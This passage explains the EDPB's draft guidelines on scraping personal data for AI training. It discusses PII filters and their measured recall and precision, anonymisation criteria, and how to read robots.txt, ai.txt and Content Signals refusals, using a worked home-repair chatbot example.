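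Paragraph 65 of the scraping draft covers only the second half of this. Paragraph 61 implies the first half, since it lets developers consider existing measures when they judge how likely harm is. The final version also makes Example 7 easier to explain. Naming sources and helping people exercise their rights are at least partly legal duties, so they would add nothing under a strict reading of paragraph 65. Under the final version, they can contribute to the initial weighing, and the board should say so when it finalises the scraping guidelines.

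According to Foley & Lardner, the final version cites a recent EU court ruling that a business can rely on legitimate interest only if it tells people which specific interest it is pursuing when it collects their data. Scrapers have no contact with people at that point, so it is prudent for developers to publish a notice naming the interest before the crawler starts.

The board also cites a 2026 ruling that a business cannot rely on legitimate interest to obtain data from another company if it knew, or ought to have known, that the data had been collected unlawfully. For buyers of scraped datasets, the French authority's 2024 advice, which tolerates minor breaches by the seller, may now be too lenient if the breach concerns the collection itself. A buyer that doesn't ask how the data were collected would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

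Wery asks how far an authority may replace a company's balancing with its own where the law leaves the company some discretion. The final text leaves this open. Scraping involves so many competing factors that two careful people could reach different results from the same facts. A developer with a detailed assessment could at least show that its result was reasonable.

### Models that cannot forget

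National Law Review bases an objection on the EDPB's admission, in paragraph 60, that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Mitigating measures can tip the balance in a developer's favour because they reduce the interference with people's rights, but a filter on the model's output only stops the data from appearing and leaves it in the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. If such measures are enough to pass, the argument goes, the test rewards the developer's effort instead of assessing the actual impact on people.

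The objection is strongest on timing. A developer must have a legal basis when it collects the data, and it cannot create one later by changing the finished model. If the home-repair developer scraped private landlords' phone numbers without a legal basis in March, a filter added in September may protect the landlords from nuisance calls, but it does not make the March collection lawful. The draft does not suggest otherwise. For its safeguards to count, a developer has to plan them before collection and include them in the assessment.

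Filters do reduce some of the interference, despite the claim that they don't, because part of the harm comes from what a model reveals. The landlord is better off if strangers can't get his or her number out of the chatbot, and the board is entitled to count that. But filters can miss things, and users can find ways around them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Filters also do little for someone who did not want a company to use their posts at all, because the company has already used them.

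The objection doesn't apply to most of the measures in paragraph 66, because they take effect before training ends. A post that the crawler never copied cannot end up in the model. Replacing names with placeholders keeps the model from learning them, and removing duplicates helps because models are more likely to repeat text that appears many times in the training data. A developer should give these measures much more weight in its assessment than output filters. Its promises to respond to complaints later should get the least weight, since the right response may be impossible.

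Foley & Lardner reports that a company that has to accept an objection should, as a rule, also grant a related request for deletion. The home-repair developer could delete the person's posts from its dataset within minutes. But to remove their influence from the model, it might have to retrain the model without them, which would be expensive for one person and prohibitively so for a steady stream of requests. The EDPB hopes that "machine unlearning", which makes a model lose specific data without full retraining, may one day guarantee deletion. Until then, a chance to object before collection protects people far more than the same chance a year later.

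National Law Review concludes that, in practice, companies will comply more by keeping a defensible record of their diligence than by showing that they interfere less with people's rights. Authorities can use the final guidelines on legitimate interest to resist this, because the guidelines require a company that relies on extra measures to show how they change the outcome. A developer that uses an output filter, for example, could test how often people can still extract personal data from the model with the filter on, and report the failures as well as the successes.

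## Limiting the personal data that is collected and kept

Developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model, so most data minimisation happens earlier. The EDPB lists six steps to take before collection. The first four concern the data themselves, and the last two exclude whole websites. Paragraph 38 adds measures for use during and after collection. The board describes each in only a line or two, which leaves developers to work out the details.

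### Deciding whether synthetic data will do

The board asks developers only to consider synthetic data, so the result of this step is a decision and the reasons for it. The home-repair developer could record which parts of its training set it tried to replace, how it tested the result, and what it decided. It can decide separately for different parts of the set. A language model can easily write a thousand conversations in which a customer gives a plumber an invented address, and these could replace the forum threads that contain the most personal data. The model would probably be worse at describing the odd faults that people report in thirty-year-old boilers, so the developer may need real posts for those.

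A developer has relied too much on synthetic data if the finished chatbot handles artificial questions well but real ones badly. A less visible problem is that synthetic text can contain real people's details, because a model trained on forum posts can repeat parts of them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also still a draft, warn that someone may be able to query synthetic data to learn something new about a particular person. One test the board describes is to produce the data twice, once with that person's records in the source material and once without. If an inference about the person works only on the first version, it depends on the person's own data.

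In paragraph 38, the EDPB also suggests replacing real data with synthetic data after collection, where feasible. This helps less, because a developer that scrapes the forums and then has a model rewrite every post still needs a legal basis for collecting the originals. It can, however, delete them sooner.

### Writing the collection criteria

Collection criteria are a written specification of what the crawler may copy. A usable specification would name the thirty forums, the boards within each forum, the earliest date, and the parts of each page to keep, rather than just say "German repair forums". Developers could easily forget to specify the parts of the page. Besides the posts, a forum page may show usernames, profile pictures, home towns and signatures, and a plumber's signature may well include a phone number. A scraper that keeps only the text of the posts excludes these details without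 having to recognise them.

The developer can list either the sites to include or the sites to exclude. Either list will overlook some sites, so the crawler will miss useful ones with an inclusion list and copy unwanted ones with an exclusion list. The board does not require either approach, but copying unwanted sites is worse for data minimisation, so an inclusion list is safer for any project narrow enough to use one.

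A trial crawl of a few thousand pages will show whether the criteria work. The criteria are too loose if the crawler's log contains domains that nobody approved, or if a tenth of the pages are about holidays and politics. Many forums have an off-topic board where regulars discuss their illnesses and divorces, and a criterion that names only the forum would let the crawler collect all of those posts.

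### Mapping the expected data

The board asks for "a data mapping and inventory process" before collection but does not explain what form it should take. Organisations usually map data that they already hold. A scraper has to predict what it will find, which it can do by reading a sample. If the home-repair developer read a hundred threads from each forum, it might produce an inventory like this:

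| Part of the forum | Personal data to expect | Does the model need it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Nicknames, names of landlords and tradespeople | It needs the text but not the names | Copy, then filter |
| Profiles and signatures | Names, phone numbers, home towns, pictures | No | Do not copy |
| Marketplace board | Bank details, collection addresses | No | Leave out the directory |
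| Map of members | Locations | No | Leave out the directory |
| Photos in posts | Faces, house numbers, letters, invoices | Only if the model handles images | Leave out for a text model |

The EDPB points out in paragraph 41 that collecting less personal data also makes the data easier to map and keep accurate. Four of the five rows in this inventory need no further work once the developer of a text model leaves them out.

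The developer has to choose how detailed to make the inventory. A single row for "user-generated content" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to leave out. The clearest sign that the criteria have failed is stored data of a kind the inventory doesn't list. The developer should then delete the data and correct the criteria, or the next crawl will collect more of it.

### Filtering out categories the model does not need

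Developers have to filter out data such as bank transactions and locations only if they can separate it from the rest, for instance because it is stored in particular directories. The marketplace board and the map of members would meet that condition, since each probably has its own web address and the crawler can skip any page whose address begins with it. The developer could also filter by file type to keep out photos and any location data stored inside them.

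A filter of this kind cannot catch an account number that someone posts in a thread about an unreliable plumber. The developer can look for such cases by searching the trial crawl for IBANs (international bank account numbers). *Hardening x402* (2026), which tests filters on the data that accompany automated payments, reports that pattern searches for IBANs, card numbers and email addresses produced no false matches and missed almost nothing. These have a fixed format, so the check takes little effort and is fairly reliable. If it finds more than a few account numbers, the developer has probably overlooked a part of the forum where people post them.

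### A pattern filter for phone numbers

During collection, the EDPB wants developers to filter out personal data that they can identify by its format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. It suggests regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe a pattern of characters. This one looks for German phone numbers:

```
(\+49 ?|0)[1-9]\d{1,3}[ /-]?\d{5,8}
```

It looks for Germany's country code (+49) or a zero, followed by two to four digits for the area or mobile network. Next there may be a space, slash or hyphen, and then there must be at least five more digits. Here is what it does with some invented posts:

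| Text in the post | Result |
|---|---|
| 0171 3920012 | Found |
| +49 171 3920012 | Found |
| +49 (0)171 3920012 | Missed because of the zero in brackets |
| 0171 392 00 12 | Missed because the digits are in short groups |
| 3920012 | Missed because there is no area code |
| Valve no. 0451234567 | Wrongly flagged as a phone number |

The developer could loosen the expression to catch the missed numbers, but it would then flag more part numbers, prices and measurements. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) describes a stricter phone pattern that requires a plus sign and a country code, which greatly reduces false matches. On a German forum, that pattern would miss every number written without the country code. Patterns can also miss numbers in international format. Those in *Hardening x402* missed numbers written without separators, such as +14155550182, and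 found only 78% of phone numbers overall.

### How often filters go wrong

Researchers usually report a filter's recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of real phone numbers, names or addresses that the filter finds, and *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are real. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Precision can be very poor on real web text. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran improved patterns over the Pile, a public training corpus of 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with added rules such as ignoring a number if "ISBN" or "patent" appears just before it. From a hand-checked sample, they estimated that only about 278,000 of 1.28 million suspected phone numbers were real, a precision of 22%. For email addresses it was 77%. One false match was 2147483647,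 the largest value of a common type of integer, which begins with a Dallas area code. The researchers did not measure recall because they considered it infeasible to read whole documents looking for what the filter had missed, so nobody knows how many phone numbers it left in the Pile.

Names are a bigger problem for pattern filters because they have no fixed format. They are also the most common kind of personal data that detection tools find on the web. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which names made up about 96% of the personal data detected in the Pile, and 97% in another web corpus. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a pattern filter caught 800 of 900 items in a test set of 100 documents. The 100 it missed were all people's names that it had not been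 given in advance.

Filters that use a trained model can recognise names from context. In the same test, three such filters caught all 900 items, an unusually good result on a small and tidy set of documents. In *Hardening x402*, a model-based filter found only 55% of names, partly because many were inside web addresses, with no surrounding sentence to provide context.

The most careful recent comparison is in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, by Hsu and Berlin of Cisco (2026). They set four model-based detectors to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data, then measured recall on two standard test sets. For phone numbers, recall ranged from 81% to 99.5%, depending on the detector and the test set. For a group of identity, tax and card numbers, their own detector found 97% or more in six European languages but only 65% in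 Hindi and Telugu.

Hsu and Berlin also show how much these rates depend on what counts as personal data. Their detector found 92% of social security numbers in one test set when they scored its output against their own labels. The same output scored 24% against the original labels, because those also counted numbers that nothing in the text identified as social security numbers. The GDPR defines personal data more broadly than either set of labels does. None of these detectors looks for combinations of details that identify someone, such as the only vet in a small town.

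Makers of such tools are cautious about what the tools can achieve. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that developers can use for tasks such as preparing training data. In the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues present it as an aid to data minimisation, "not as an anonymization or compliance guarantee". They warn that it may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested the filter on 100 artificial examples that came with it and reported 63% recall and 62% precision. The filter most often missed addresses in languages other than English. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, it found 87% and 95% of phone numbers. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate from someone else's test will hold on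 German forums.

Good results in development may not carry over to the web either. Minamoto and colleagues trained classifiers to find Japanese texts that reveal an identifiable person's medical history, disability or involvement in crime. Their best classifier scored above 95% on parts of the dataset held back from training. They then ran it on about a million web texts. People checked a sample of the texts it flagged and found that fewer than half contained such information. Most of the others discussed illness, disability or crime in general terms.

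Speed limits the choice of filter. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the pattern filter took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per document, while Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with name recognition, took 38. At those speeds, processing a billion documents one after another would take a little over two days with the pattern filter and more than fourteen months with Presidio. Developers can split the work between many machines, but Minamoto and colleagues estimate that their best classifier would still need more than a month on eight graphics processors for a corpus of 184 million texts. They suggest running a fast classifier over everything and a slower, more accurate one over whatever the first flags, although the second can't catch anything the first missed.

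The home-repair developer could avoid this compromise. If it has a million posts, Presidio could check them all overnight on one machine. Narrow collection criteria therefore make better filters practical and leave less personal data for them to find.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose the developer has collected 1,000,000 pages, 20,000 of which contain a phone number, and its filter has 95% recall and 80% precision. The filter catches 19,000 of the 20,000 pages and misses 1,000. Those 19,000 are 80% of the pages it flags, so it flags 23,750 in total, including 4,750 that contain no phone number.

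Wrongly flagged pages are a fairly small problem here. Even if the developer deletes every flagged page, it loses less than 0.5% of the clean ones. With a precision of 22%, as on the Pile, it would lose about 67,000 clean pages. It could lose less by deleting only the suspected number from each page, though this could remove many part numbers from a repair chatbot's training data.

The 1,000 missed pages are harder to deal with, because the developer doesn't know which they are. They make up about one in 976 unflagged pages. If someone read 500 unflagged pages at random, there would be a 60% chance of finding no phone number, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the filter had worked perfectly. A better test would be to plant a few hundred invented numbers in many different formats and count how many get through, although this would only measure the formats that somebody thought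 to include.

A missed number does not always end up in the model's answers. Subramani and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model the text that came before 483 pieces of personal data in its training set, and it completed 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was nearly 20% for email addresses and about 3% for ordinary phone numbers. If the 3% applied to the developer's model, and each missed page held one number, someone could extract about thirty of them. This is a rough estimate, because the models in the study are much smaller than today's leading ones, and the larger models in the study tended to repeat more. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) mentions research suggesting that removing some personal data can lead a model to memorise other personal data that the filter left behind.

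### What remains in public training sets

Public training sets usually come with filters for only a few types of personal data, and none of the three described here filters out names. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, also removed bank account numbers, card numbers and web addresses. FineWeb-2, a much larger web corpus, anonymised only email addresses and public IP addresses, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), which used it for training. Names and phone numbers may remain in FineWeb-2, but people can fill in a form to have theirs removed.

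Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion web images linked to their captions. Its makers had concentrated on faces, and its download program blurs those that a detection tool has found. The tool found about 91% of faces in the makers' own test, but in a set this large, that rate still leaves an enormous number of people exposed. From a random 0.1% of the set, some 12.8 million samples, the auditors estimated that the tool had missed at least 100 million real faces overall.

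Besides faces, the auditors found passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed the résumés of people with a public presence online. Some image files also contained full names and precise locations in hidden data that cameras and software attach to photos. Blurring faces does not remove any of this information. An inventory with a row for "documents in photos" might have prompted the dataset's makers to look for such documents, although they did warn users that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data.

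The audit relied partly on Presidio, which flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers. The auditors therefore checked its matches by hand before counting them, and they regard their figures as minimums. Developers who read an audit of a dataset they want to use should remember that it can miss personal data for the same reasons the original filter did.

### Replacing, pseudonymising and anonymising

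Once a filter has found a name or number, the developer can delete it or replace it with a label or an invented one. Deletion can leave a broken sentence, so *The German Commons* uses generic replacements to keep the sentence structure intact. Invented names read more naturally, but each person must keep the same invented name throughout a thread, or the model will learn from conversations in which people seem to change identity. All these methods depend on the filter, so any name or number it misses stays in the text.

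The EDPB wants developers to anonymise personal data where feasible, and otherwise to pseudonymise them. If the home-repair developer replaces each nickname with a code and stores the list matching codes to nicknames separately, it has pseudonymised the posts. They are still personal data for the developer, because it can look up who wrote what. Destroying the list would help, but it would not necessarily make the posts anonymous.

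Anonymisation is attractive because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but the standard is high. The EDPB says that a dataset that includes someone's name, email address or phone number is not anonymous, and no further test is necessary. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. In the example above, the GDPR would still apply to the entire set because of the 1,000 missed pages, unless the developer could separate them from the rest.

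If a dataset has no such obvious flaws, the developer can test it against three criteria. The first is *no record isolation*, which means that no individual has a unique combination of values in the data. A record is everything in the dataset that is known to relate to one person, so 400 posts by one forum user under the same code form a single record, which is almost certain to be unique.

The law firm William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* says the second criterion, *no linkage*, means that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. This criterion is especially hard to meet with scraped text because the original is usually still online. Anyone could paste a distinctive sentence from the training set into a search engine and find the original post and the poster's nickname.

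The third criterion is *no inference*, which means that nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. The EDPB defines this as a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests and doesn't just follow from general knowledge. Someone might infer from a thousand posts that a certain type of boiler tends to leak, but that isn't a conclusion about any particular owner. If a user asks how to fit a stairlift in a house on a named street, however, a reader could infer that someone who lives there has trouble walking.

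A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. One that fails a criterion needs further analysis and is not automatically personal data, but the home-repair developer should not count on its forum posts passing. Statistics drawn from the posts, such as how often each type of boiler develops each fault, would be more likely to pass. The developer should assume that the GDPR still applies to the posts themselves and treat pseudonymisation as a way of reducing harm.

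Anonymising personal data is itself a form of processing, so the developer needs a legal basis for it. The EDPB says that anonymising data immediately and deleting the originals can count in the developer's favour in the balancing test for legitimate interest. It also tells developers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which should discourage them from using those terms for a corpus they have only filtered with a few regular expressions.

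### Can anyone map a crawl in advance?

*Regulating the Irreversible*, an article on the Privacy World blog, objects that the board admits the limits of what a controller can know but does not always adjust its requirements to match. In paragraph 14, the board accepts that scrapers, and companies that obtain scraped data, may find it hard to determine exactly which personal data a dataset contains and whose they are. The board says it is "not obvious" how they can meet the duty to demonstrate compliance, but that they must still meet it. If a crawler follows every link it finds, nobody knows which pages it will reach, so a complete inventory before collection is impossible.

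The board says developers should narrow their criteria for collecting data, which would also help them show that the processing is necessary. They may still train on large volumes of data. For example, ten million posts from thirty known forums are easier to describe than ten thousand pages from anywhere on the web.

That answer is convincing for the home-repair developer. It doesn't need an open crawl, and if it ran one anyway, it would be choosing not to know what it collected. The answer is weaker for a general-purpose model, whose developer wants variety and can't list in advance every site that might be useful. Narrow criteria could make such a model much less general. Its developer could still limit languages, page types and parts of pages, but it would not know what was on most of the pages it copied.

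The objection is weaker if an inventory can rest on a sample. The auditors of CommonPool examined a thousandth of its 12.8 billion images and still learned which kinds of personal data were present and roughly how common some of them were. A developer could do the same with a trial crawl, or with an older public crawl of the same kind, before starting the full one. If it found résumés and passports, it could add a filter for them or exclude their sources.

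The developer should state the limits of sampling. Even if the auditors had checked all 12.8 million samples perfectly and found no documents of a certain kind, the full set could still have contained about 3,000 of them (at the usual 95% confidence level). The developer also learns little from a sample about whose data the set contains. That matters more for informing people and answering their requests than for minimisation, which mainly requires knowing which kinds of data to keep out.

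The EDPB does not say whether a sample is enough. The final version could address most of the objection by accepting inventories based on samples, provided that developers report how they chose the sample and how much it could have missed. In the meantime, a developer that runs an open crawl without even a trial cannot give a good answer if an authority asks what it expected to collect.

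## Leaving out sites that refuse scraping

In the last of its six steps before collection, the EDPB expects developers to leave out whole websites that "clearly oppose" scraping through technical measures, however useful their pages would be. In practice, that mostly means checking a small text file called robots.txt. The file is easy to fetch, but it can be surprisingly hard to work out what the site's owner meant by it.

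### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994 so that website owners could ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which agrees internet standards, made it a formal standard in 2022. That standard, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out rules that a program can follow without human judgement.

The file is always directly after the site's name, as in example.com/robots.txt. It covers only that address, so a forum at forum.example.com needs its own. The file consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and then lists the parts of the site they may or may not fetch. A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization, and follows the rules under it. If no group names it, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group either, it may fetch everything.

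Within a group, the crawler compares each rule with the beginning of the page's address. When several rules match, it follows the longest one because that is the most specific. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow rule. If no rule matches, the crawler may access the page.

If the server returns an error code in the 400s, meaning the file is unavailable, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server fails and returns a code in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed. After a long failure, for example 30 days, it may treat the file as unavailable or keep using an old copy. Normally, the crawler should not rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours.

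The codes in the 400s include 403, "forbidden", which a server can send to visitors it wants to keep out. If a server answers every request from a crawler this way, including the request for robots.txt, then under the standard the file counts as unavailable and the crawler may try any page. A developer should nonetheless take that answer as a refusal.

Koster and colleagues stress that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that never reads the file will usually get the disallowed pages anyway.

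### ai.txt, CAPTCHAs and blocked crawlers

Website owners can use an ai.txt file to state what AI developers may do with their content. Unlike robots.txt, it can distinguish between some uses, but there is no agreed standard for it. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) classes it as a declaration with nothing to enforce it. Some ai.txt files contain only ordinary sentences, which a simple crawler can't interpret.

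Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. In every country, more than 93% of the sites that refused AI training did so mainly through robots.txt, so a developer that reads that file properly will find most declared refusals.

A CAPTCHA is a real barrier because the server withholds the page until the visitor passes the test. A developer can overlook a line in robots.txt, but it has to build or buy a tool to defeat a CAPTCHA. However, a CAPTCHA can be a less clear sign that the owner objects to scraping, because many sites use one to stop attacks or fake accounts. If a repair forum shows a CAPTCHA on its registration page but leaves its threads open, it hasn't obviously refused to let anyone scrape the threads.

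The EDPB groups CAPTCHAs, robots.txt and ai.txt with "robots authentication" and describes them all as imposing an action that only a human can carry out. That is true of a CAPTCHA, but robots.txt and ai.txt are requests that impose no action on anyone. The board can reasonably ask developers to respect both kinds of measure. But evading a barrier such as a CAPTCHA is deliberate, and an authority would probably judge it more harshly than misreading a robots.txt file, so the final version should distinguish barriers from requests.

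Some servers also block crawlers by name. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 16.9% of reputable news sites blocked two crawler names associated with the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than half of those sites also barred the two names in robots.txt. The blocks depended entirely on the name the crawler gave, so a new crawler with an unfamiliar name would have received the pages. On many of these sites, it would also have found no matching rule in robots.txt.

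### A file that bars one AI crawler

Suppose one of the thirty repair forums has this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/rules.html
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler. The home-repair developer has just built its own and called it RepairBot. Under the standard, the file has these effects:

| Crawler | Page | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
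| GPTBot | /threads/dripping-tap | Barred | Its own group closes the whole site |
| GPTBot | /members/rules.html | Barred | The group for other crawlers does not apply to it |
| RepairBot | /threads/dripping-tap | Allowed | No rule matches |
| RepairBot | /members/anna | Barred | The rule for /members/ matches |
| RepairBot | /members/rules.html | Allowed | The longer rule wins |

RepairBot may therefore copy every thread on the forum. The draft does not settle whether the forum nevertheless "clearly opposes" scraping.

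On a literal reading, it doesn't. The owner's rule for all other crawlers closes only the members' pages. Perhaps the owner objects to OpenAI in particular. Lawenda found that between 20% (in Poland) and 42% (in Slovakia) of sites barring AI crawlers by name listed only one operator's crawlers. Copyright law also gives this reading some support. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough to reserve the publishers' rights.

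On the cautious reading, an owner who barred GPTBot has also refused RepairBot. The owner could not have named a crawler that did not exist yet, and barring every unnamed crawler would also have shut out search engines, unless the owner listed each one to admit. The owner probably barred GPTBot because it gathers material for AI, which RepairBot also does. The developer also cannot treat RepairBot's absence from the file as permission, since the board says that a robots.txt file that does not apply is not consent.

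The literal reading gives more weight to the word "clearly", and an authority might struggle to fine a developer whose crawler the file allowed. But this reading is less convincing the more crawlers a site bars. The reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied mentioned 15.5 AI crawlers on average. If a site bars fifteen AI crawlers, the operator of a sixteenth can hardly claim to be unsure whether the site objects to AI scraping.

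The home-repair developer can be cautious, because it would lose only one forum out of thirty. It could keep a list of crawlers known to gather training data and treat a complete ban on any of them as a refusal. It should also respect a file that bars every crawler from the whole site, even if the file doesn't mention AI, because the board asks whether the site opposes scraping.

### Partial refusals, terms of service and search

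The sample file also closes the members' pages to all crawlers. It makes more sense to leave out only those pages, which in this case also contain the most personal data, than to drop the whole forum. The draft refers to excluding "websites", so a very strict reader might drop the whole forum, but that would go further than the owner asked. The question will seldom arise with rules aimed at AI. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites that named an AI crawler barred it from the entire site 98.4% of the time.

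Other site owners refuse scraping in their terms of service. The sixth step covers only technical measures, so it does not apply to these refusals. They can still count in the balancing test, because a developer would struggle to claim that users expected AI training if the site's own terms ruled it out.

How often refusals in terms of service matter depends on the size of the sites. Lawenda estimated that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries refused data mining or AI training in their terms. In Germany, counting such refusals would add about 5% to the total. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues in which restrictions in terms of service covered 45% of C4, a well-known training corpus, and often contradicted robots.txt. Lawenda counted sites, most of them small, while the audit measured shares of a corpus, to which large sites contribute far more text. The developer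 of a general-purpose model therefore has more reason to worry about terms of service, while the home-repair developer can have someone read all thirty sets of terms.

Many owners want to appear in search results but do not want anyone to train AI on their pages. Ordinary robots.txt rules can't express this, because they refer to a crawler's name and not its purpose, and some crawlers gather pages for both. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which an owner can add to the file like this:

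```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

RFC 9309 allows crawlers to interpret extra lines of this kind but doesn't require it, so RepairBot could skip the line, find no disallow rule, and copy the site without breaking the standard. But the guidelines are about scraping for AI training, and this owner has refused exactly that, even if the developer argues that the site opposes only a later use of what crawlers collect. The refusal is clearer than a ban on GPTBot because nobody has to guess the reason. Content Signals are also common in some countries, accounting for 81% of refusals in Czechia and 75% in Slovakia in Lawenda's survey.

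### Refusals that come after collection

If a developer lawfully copied a forum in 2023 and the forum bars AI crawlers in 2026, the board does not tell the developer to delete the copied pages. The sixth step applies before collection. Robots.txt also governs only the fetching of pages, not copies the developer already has.

That argument works better for an old model than for a new one. If the developer finished training in 2024, the forum had not yet refused, and removing the posts from the model now would be very difficult. If it starts training another model in 2026, it is processing the posts again and needs a legal basis. By then the forum's users may well know about the refusal, which makes the new use harder to justify. It is prudent to check every site again before each training run, and a company that buys a scraped dataset should do the same before accepting it.

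Many developers face this problem without having run a crawler, because they use text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages dating back to 2008. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but the site's owner can change the file at any time afterwards, as Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version of an open language model built by Swiss public institutions, describes how the team applied websites' refusals to data that had already been crawled. The team ranked websites by the amount of text they contributed to two large web corpora and selected the top million for English and the top million for other languages. In January 2025 it downloaded the robots.txt file of every selected site it could reach and checked it for rules blocking AI crawlers on a list. It then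 removed whatever those rules blocked from all the data collected between 2013 and 2024. The team estimates that this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

The method misses some refusals. The team didn't check sites outside the two lists, and it kept the pages of any site whose robots.txt file was unavailable. Some of those sites had gone offline. If a forum closed in 2019, for example, no one can add a refusal to its robots.txt now, but its users' posts remain in the old crawls.

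The second version of the model also handles images. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one collection of web pages with images, keeping only material from sites in the team's robots.txt records would have discarded about 96% of it. The team instead kept material from unchecked sites and removed only material from sites known to refuse, which discarded about 2%. The 2% figure doesn't show how many sites object, because the team had no record for the great majority of the material.

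Some image datasets gave only the address where each image was stored, not the page where it had appeared. Xu and colleagues reported that they could not apply sites' refusals to those datasets. The home-repair developer can avoid this problem by storing each post with its page address and collection date.

### What obeying costs in data and performance

Fan and colleagues tested whether models get worse when developers respect refusals. They took a corpus of educational web pages and removed the sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They trained one model on each version, both with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and 100 billion tokens of training text. Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8%, which is no real difference. Removing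 another 1,158 news publishers hardly changed the result.

The model trained without the sites that refused scraping did worse in narrower areas, namely facts from tables and lists, and questions written to mislead it. In a further experiment, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on a final 100 billion tokens. Restoring the refusing medical sites for this last stage raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical score did not improve. Restoring news or science sites brought no consistent benefit.

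These results are encouraging for developers who want to comply, but they come from very small models, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would lose more. The share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler also rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues.

Obeying refusals also changes the mix of sources. The same researchers compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer that respects every refusal and does nothing else would lose much more good journalism than bad. This makes it harder to follow the EDPB's recommendation, elsewhere in the draft, to scrape reliable sources so that personal data is accurate. To offset this, the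 developer would have to leave out known misinformation sites or pay publishers for access.

One reason the losses are small is that other sites republish so much. Fan and colleagues measured the share of documents that had a 50-word passage in common with the *New York Times*, which had refused scraping. Leaving out sites that refused lowered that share only from 0.354% to 0.267%. The copies help the model but weaken the protection. If a newspaper that bars AI crawlers names someone, that person's name can still reach the training set through a copy on another site.

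How much data the home-repair developer loses by leaving out these sites depends on which forums it wants. Lawenda found refusals on only 0.70% of German sites, but on 31.3% of the 131 German sites that rank among the world's 10,000 most popular. Small forums will seldom refuse. These rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, whose crawler rarely records sites that block it. In Slovakia, where Lawenda could sample randomly from all registered addresses, the rate was 4.30%, compared with 2.94% using the Common Crawl list.

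### From an optional safeguard to an expected step

Opinion 28/2024 listed respecting robots.txt as one of several mitigating measures that a developer could consider if people's interests outweighed its own. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024) summarised the measure as leaving out websites whose terms clearly object to scraping, for example by respecting robots.txt or ai.txt. The EDPB described the listed measures as examples, separate from what the GDPR already requires. A developer that ignored robots.txt gave up a useful argument but could try to compensate with other safeguards.

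The draft places leaving out sites that refuse scraping under data minimisation, which is a legal requirement, and its new list of mitigating measures no longer mentions robots.txt. The board now expects everyone to respect these refusals.

This gives developers that ignore refusals less room to compensate. In the balancing test, strong pseudonymisation might still offset some of the harm of scraping a site that refused. Under data minimisation, however, the board asks developers to exclude the site and mentions no alternative. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that ignoring robots.txt "now carries direct GDPR consequences" for the balancing test. That is premature while the rules are still a draft, but the board is clearly heading in that direction.

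The draft is narrower than the 2024 opinion in one respect. The opinion's measure covered sites that object to scraping in their terms, whereas the draft's covers only sites that object through technical means.

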